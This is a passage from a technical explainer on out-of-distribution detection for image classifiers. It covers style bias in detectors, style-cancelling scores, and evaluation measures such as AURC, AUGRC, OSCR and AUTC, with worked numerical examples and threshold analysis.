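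Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so they argue that its AUROC should be near 50% for any set of images. It was near 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged heavily blurred photographs and accepted heavily noisy ones. They also tended to accept renditions. Other convolutional architectures gave similar results.

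A random network's output still depends on the pixels, so blur can be expected to change it. The test shows that a detection score can respond to image quality without any learned knowledge of objects. It doesn't explain the results for trained networks, which err in the opposite direction on renditions by flagging them instead of accepting them, so training must have added that bias.

A detector that reacts to style can appear better at finding new classes if the benchmark's new-class images come from a different source than its known-class images. On OpenImage-O, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points and ASH-B beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, where the sources match, ViM had no lead over MSP and ASH-B was 0.3 points behind it. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which these scores disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to flag pictures resembling textures, while ASH-B tended to flag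 pictures resembling text.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and recorded only the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer filter's output. These statistics capture contrast and stroke texture but hardly anything about which digit the image shows. They separated MNIST from notMNIST, a set with a similar background, with an AUROC of 99.79%, compared with 88.77% for MSP. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on this standard benchmark without recognising digits.

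On the same benchmark, MSP's AUROC against notMNIST fell to 32.54% when the researchers also required the detector to accept digits in other styles: house numbers and a second set of handwritten digits.

### Removing style from the score

The same researchers proposed a score, SEM, that tries to cancel out style. They assume that an image's features $x$ consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Then

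$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

They estimate $p(x)$ from the last layer's features and $p(x_n)$, the style part, from the first layer's statistics. Suppose $\log p(x)$ is −21 for a sharp photograph of a dog, −50 for a blurred one, and −45 for a sharp photograph of a new class. Style accounts for −1 of the score in each sharp photograph and −30 in the blurred one. By $p(x)$ alone, the new class scores higher than the blurred dog. After subtracting $\log p(x_n)$, both dogs score −20 and the new class scores −44.

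On the digits, SEM's AUROC against notMNIST was 96.74%. The researchers also trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, then tested whether each detector could accept X-rays from two other sources and reject CT scans. MSP's AUROC was only 11.31%, which means that it scored a CT scan as more familiar than a chest X-ray about 89% of the time. SEM's was 99.51%. However, the two new sources supplied only 375 X-rays, all from infected patients.

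SEM does worse when an unusual style is a sign that the image belongs to an unknown class. An image in a very strange style has a tiny $p(x_n)$, and subtracting its logarithm can raise the score enough for the detector to accept the image. That may be why, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, SEM accepted 99.70% of handwritten digits at the threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images, compared with 93.54% for MSP. In the X-ray test, SEM's AUROC against CIFAR-10 photographs was 52.50%, while the Mahalanobis score's was 77.05%. The independence assumption is also doubtful for real photographs, because unusual objects often appear in unusual-looking pictures.

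### Does better detection make classifiers less robust?

Outlier exposure can improve detection of new classes but reduce accuracy on shifted images of known ones. Results like this have led to the claim that there is a trade-off between detection and robustness.

If a detector should flag every shift, detection inevitably conflicts with robustness. A perfectly robust network would give the same output for a sketch and a photograph of the same class, so no score computed from that output could tell them apart. The high acceptance rates of the CLIP models in Averly and Chao's test show the beginning of this effect. If the detector should accept known classes regardless of style, the conflict disappears, because ignoring style helps both classification and detection.

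Zhang and colleagues' results with data augmentation support this for near-OOD images. The table shows results for ResNet-50s with SHE as the detector. Accuracy is calculated over the ordinary and shifted images combined.

| Training | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.35% | 61.21% | 83.04% |
| Images in artistic styles | 55.44% | 66.64% | 82.64% |
| AugMix | 57.46% | 69.66% | 83.06% |
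| DeepAugment | 57.82% | 68.27% | 78.85% |

AugMix raises accuracy by 3.1 points and near-OOD AUROC by 8.5 without lowering far-OOD AUROC. DeepAugment gives the highest accuracy but lowers far-OOD AUROC by 4.2 points. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the far-OOD results, but DeepAugment, like SEM, may weaken a detector's response to unusual styles, which often help it identify far-OOD images.

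Larger pretrained models also improve both accuracy and the detection of new classes. Zhang and colleagues added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and compared it with a vision transformer of the same size trained with ImageNet labels. DINOv2 was more accurate and detected new classes better, on both near- and far-OOD images, whether or not the images to be accepted included shifted ones. The conflict seen with outlier exposure is therefore specific to some training methods, and an engineer can check for it by measuring accuracy on shifted images before and after adding a detector's training step.

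## Measures that combine wrong answers with rejected inputs

If one system has higher accuracy and another has higher AUROC, an engineer has to decide how to weight the two. Jaeger and colleagues consider any such weighting hard to justify and argue for a single score that covers the classifier and its detector together. They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve.

### The risk-coverage curve

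Suppose a system accepts images in order of confidence, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share of images accepted so far. Selective risk is the share of those accepted images that the classifier labelled wrongly. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With N test images, the area under it is the average

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e_k}{k}$$

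where $e_k$ is the number of wrong answers among the k most confident images. Lower is better.

For example, two classifiers label the same ten images. Classifier A mislabels the two images it is least confident about, while Classifier B mislabels only the one it is most confident about.

| Images accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
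| Selective risk, B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The averages are 0.031 for A and 0.293 for B. B is more accurate (90% against 80%), but its AURC is more than nine times as high, because no threshold can reject its mistake without rejecting all the other images too. B is the better choice only if the system accepts all ten images.

### AUGRC and the criticism of AURC

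Some of the same researchers later found fault with AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives far too much weight to confident mistakes. B's single mistake makes the risk 100% at the first step and 50% at the second, simply because the system has accepted so few images by then. They propose dividing by the number of all images instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

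$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e_k}{N}$$

B's mistake now adds 0.1 at every step, so B's AUGRC is 0.10, while A's is 0.03. A still does better, but by a factor of about three instead of nine. The two measures differ more on larger tests. Among 10,000 images, AURC weights a mistake at the top of the ranking about 14 times as heavily as one halfway down, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

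Two more classifiers show how this weighting can reverse a comparison. The AUROC in the table is for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Classifier | Positions of its mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9th and 10th | 80% | 100% | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| B | 1st | 90% | 0% | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| C | 1st and 10th | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| D | 4th and 6th | 80% | 44% | 0.174 | 0.12 |

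C and D are equally accurate, and C is slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. C also has the better AUGRC. But D has a much lower AURC, because C made one of its mistakes on the image it was most confident about.

AUGRC can't reverse a comparison in this way. If $a$ is accuracy and $F$ is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, then in a large test

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-F)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

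Raising $a$ or $F$ while keeping the other fixed lowers AUGRC. A perfect ranking leaves only the second term, and random scores make AUGRC equal to half the error rate.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Much of the worse AURC came from just four very confident mistakes out of the classifier's 446. The images behind such mistakes were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, so errors in the test labels may worsen a classifier's AURC. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

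Selective risk is still the right measure for some purposes. Traub and colleagues recommend it when a patient whose scan was accepted wants to know how often the system misdiagnoses accepted scans, but they object to averaging it over every threshold. An engineer who plans to accept only the most confident 10% of images should care a great deal about confident mistakes, but can report the selective risk at 10% coverage instead of the average.

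### The open-set classification rate

The examples so far contain only known classes. A tester can include new-class images in AURC or AUGRC by counting each accepted one as a wrong answer. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) measures the two groups separately. At each threshold, the tester calculates the share of known-class images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and the share of new-class images that it accepts. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, which papers usually summarise by the area under it.

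In the earlier example with five images, the known-class images had MSPs of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45, and the new-class images had 0.60 and 0.30. If the classifier mislabels only the known-class image with an MSP of 0.45, the curve can't rise above ⅔ and the area under it is ⅔. The AUROC is 5/6 whichever labels the classifier assigns. The area equals accuracy multiplied by $A_{\text{right}}$, the AUROC for separating correctly classified images from new classes, so it is the same quantity as OpenAUC.

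OSCR therefore penalises wrong labels, which don't affect AUROC, but it doesn't reward a detector for flagging them. If the mislabelled image had an MSP of 0.99 instead of 0.45, the area under the OSCR curve would still be ⅔, while AURC and AUGRC would both get worse.

### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues designed outlier-aware accuracy for covariate shift, where a system should ideally label the shifted images correctly and flag those it can't. At a given threshold, it is the number of accepted images with the right label plus the number of flagged shifted images that would have been mislabeled, divided by the total number of test images.

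Suppose a test contains 100 photographs and 100 sketches, and the classifier labels 40 of the sketches correctly. A detector accepts 95 photographs, 88 of them correctly labelled, and 50 sketches, 35 of them correctly labelled. Of the 50 sketches it flags, 45 are mislabelled. Outlier-aware accuracy is (88 + 35 + 45)/200, or 84%. A second detector that treated the photographs the same way but flagged every sketch would score (88 + 60)/200, or 74%, because it would reject all 40 correctly labelled sketches. Yet the second detector would have the higher AUROC for telling sketches from photographs.

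The result depends on how many shifted images the test includes. A misclassified photograph counts against the system even if the detector flags it.

Wang and colleagues also average the measure over many thresholds. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, MSP had the highest average (0.661), followed by the maximum logit (0.658) and the energy score (0.655). The order was reversed for AUROC averaged over their large-scale tests, with 78.1% for MSP, 79.3% for the maximum logit and 79.4% for energy. These differences are small. Outlier exposure made a larger difference, lowering MSP's average on the combined measure to 0.623.

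### AUTC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how far apart the two groups are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) that a wide gap makes it easier to choose a threshold that will keep working. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) for scores between 0 and 1 that are higher for more suspicious images, such as 1 − MSP.

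The tester plots two error rates against the threshold, the share of known-class images flagged and the share of new-class images missed, and averages the areas under the two curves. The first area equals the average score of the known-class images, and the second equals one minus the average score of the new-class images. The measure therefore simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{known}})\right)$$

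where $\bar{s}$ is an average score. It is 0 if every known-class image scores 0 and every new-class image scores 1, and ½ if the two averages are equal. In one of their invented examples, a detector with an AUROC of 98.5% has an AUTC of 20.9%, while one with a slightly better AUROC of 99.0% has a worse AUTC of 27.1%.

However, rescaling the scores can change AUTC without changing any decision. In the five-image example, using 1 − MSP as the score gives an AUTC of 0.387. Halving every score raises it to 0.443, even though halving the threshold too would flag the same images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and leave open whether a wide gap makes a detector more reliable on new kinds of images.

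### How detectors rank under the combined measures

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked detectors by AURC and AUGRC on four small-image datasets. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, then identified the detectors that were statistically tied for best in each test.

Scores based on softmax probabilities, including MSP, were the best at finding wrong answers on ordinary images with both networks, but other scores were better at detecting new classes. With the convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit did well on near-OOD images, but scores based on feature geometry overtook them as the new classes became less similar to the known ones. With the transformer, GradNorm and a score that measures how well the features can be reconstructed from their usual pattern were the most consistent.

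Monte Carlo dropout, a popular technique, helped only when there were many classes. It runs the network repeatedly, here 50 times, with random parts switched off, and combines the answers. On ordinary test images, dropout worsened the best AUGRC for CIFAR-10's ten classes (from 0.0039 to 0.0045) but improved it for TinyImageNet's 200 (from 0.097 to 0.091).

In their tests on new classes, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out the known-class images that the classifier got wrong, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend. Every failure is then a new-class image, and the share of failures is the same for every detector used with that classifier. It follows from the formula for AUGRC that AUGRC and $A_{\text{right}}$ must rank those detectors in the same order. The two orders can differ only when the classifier's mistakes stay in the test or when the detectors are used with different classifiers.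 AURC can still give another order, as it did for classifiers C and D, because it puts extra weight on confident failures.

AUGRC values from different OOD sets aren't comparable either, because they depend on the proportion of new-class images. If new-class images outnumber the others three to one, even a perfect detector has an AUGRC of ½ × 0.75², or 0.28.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested both kinds of failure together, using a system that computes two scores for each image. The system accepts an image only if its MSP passes one threshold and its OOD score passes another. Their version of AURC, DS-AURC (for "double scoring"), uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk at each level of coverage. Coverage counts only known-class images. The table gives results for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

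| Scores used | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Energy alone | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| Mahalanobis alone | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| MSP and energy | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 0.226 | 0.077 |

Neither OOD score beats MSP when used alone. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowers the area by 21% on far-OOD images but only 6% on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the best additional scores lower it by 15% on far-OOD images and 3% on near-OOD images. Li and colleagues conclude that OOD methods clearly help on far-OOD images but help only marginally on near-OOD images.

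Adding a second score can never make the best achievable DS-AURC worse, because its threshold can always be set low enough to accept every image. Only the size of the improvement is therefore evidence that the second score helps, and the measured improvement is an overestimate because the best thresholds are chosen on the test images. The difference between the improvements on near-OOD and far-OOD images also depends on the network. With DINOv3, a larger pretrained transformer, adding ReAct lowered DS-AURC by 13% on near-OOD images (from 0.168 to 0.146) and by 18% on far-OOD images (from 0.048 to 0.039).

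On CIFAR-100, better training improved results on near-OOD images more than adding a second score did. SURE+, a training recipe that combines image mixing with methods for finding more stable weights, lowered the near-OOD area by 14% with MSP alone, from 0.202 to 0.173. It also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which accounts for some of the improvement. With DINOv3 on ImageNet, adding ReAct as a second score to the network without SURE+ lowered the near-OOD area by 13%, while SURE+ with MSP alone lowered it by only 7%.

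Accuracy and AUROC can both improve while the system as a whole gets worse. Li and colleagues found that training with CutMix slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and improved the AUROC for flagging handwritten digits as unknown. But the classifier's confidence became less useful for detecting its mistakes, and ordinary training scored better on the combined measures.

### When unknown objects are rare

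When OOD images are rare, most alarms can be false even if AUROC is high, as with the CIFAR-10 detector described earlier. The table shows how the fraction of alarms that are correct changes with the share of OOD inputs, for a threshold that flags 5% of ID images and 70% of OOD images. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, this threshold produces 565 alarms, of which only 70 (about 12%) are correct.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Alarms that are right | Accepted images that are OOD |
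|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 61% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 93% | 24% |

When new classes are rare in practice, a benchmark with equal numbers of known and new images overstates the share of new images among both the rejected and the accepted images. Rejections therefore look more reliable than they are, and accepted images look less safe.

If 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector would have to catch the same 70% of them while flagging only about 0.7% of ID images for half its alarms to be right. The part of the ROC curve below a 0.7% false positive rate contributes at most 0.7 points to AUROC, so two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ greatly there.

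Some of the "false" alarms may still be useful. If the classifier had mislabelled 300 of the 495 flagged ID images, 370 of the 565 alarms would have prevented a wrong answer. The share of correct alarms would then be 12% if the detector is meant to find new classes, or 65% if it is meant to catch failures.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar images

A benchmark can set a new threshold for each OOD dataset, but a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this with ODIN, a detector that sharpens the differences in MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image. With CIFAR-10 as the source of known classes, they set one threshold to flag 5% of its images and another to give equal error rates when CIFAR-100 supplied the new classes. The second threshold flagged 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

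| New-class images | AUROC | Missed at the first threshold | Missed at the second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| House numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

At the first threshold, the detector misses between one in 23 and one in two of the new-class images, depending on the dataset. At the second, it misses far fewer but raises nearly four times as many false alarms.

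Thresholds tuned on one kind of new class may not work well on another. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 as the new classes, then tested them on handwritten digits. The F1 score for accepting correctly labelled images was 26.0%, compared with 31.9% for thresholds chosen on the digits. The chosen MSP threshold was 0.927, while the best one for the digits was 0.371. Using both scores together still did better than using either alone, which gave 24.4% and 24.9%.

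Covariate shift causes a different problem because it also changes the scores of images from known classes. In Averly and Chao's test, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs accepted only 71.6% of renditions. If all the known-class images in the example with 1% OOD inputs were renditions, the detector would wrongly flag about 2,800 of them per 10,000 inputs instead of 495. Even if it still caught 70% of the images from new classes, they would make up only about 2% of the images it flagged.

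An engineer could lower the threshold until the detector flagged only 5% of the renditions. This needs no class labels, but it only restores the alarm rate. The ResNet-50 in that test labelled 36.2% of renditions correctly, so if the detector accepted 95% of them, the classifier would have mislabelled at least 62% of the accepted images. For the same reason, a threshold that keeps selective risk below 5% on clean images may not do so on shifted ones. To measure the risk there, the engineer needs some labelled images from the new source.

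### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the true class among the first k answers? | Top-k accuracy | Whether mistakes come with low confidence |
| Does the score rank known classes above new ones? | AUROC | Wrong labels, the threshold and how common new classes are |
| How often are accepted answers wrong at a planned coverage? | Selective risk at that coverage | Other coverages, which AURC averages with extra weight on confident mistakes |
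| How many wrong answers get through, averaged over all thresholds? | AUGRC | Performance at the threshold in use |
| How many known-class images does the system accept and label correctly as it lets in more new-class images? | OSCR | Whether the detector flags mislabelled images of known classes |
| Does the system label shifted images correctly or else flag them? | Outlier-aware accuracy | Credit for flagging mistakes on clean images |
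| How far apart are the average scores of known and new classes? | AUTC | Overlap between the two groups |
| What share of alarms will be right? | Precision at the chosen threshold, given the expected share of OOD inputs | OOD images that the detector misses |
| Does a threshold still work on images from a new source? | Share flagged and selective risk on labelled images from that source | Sources that nobody has tested |
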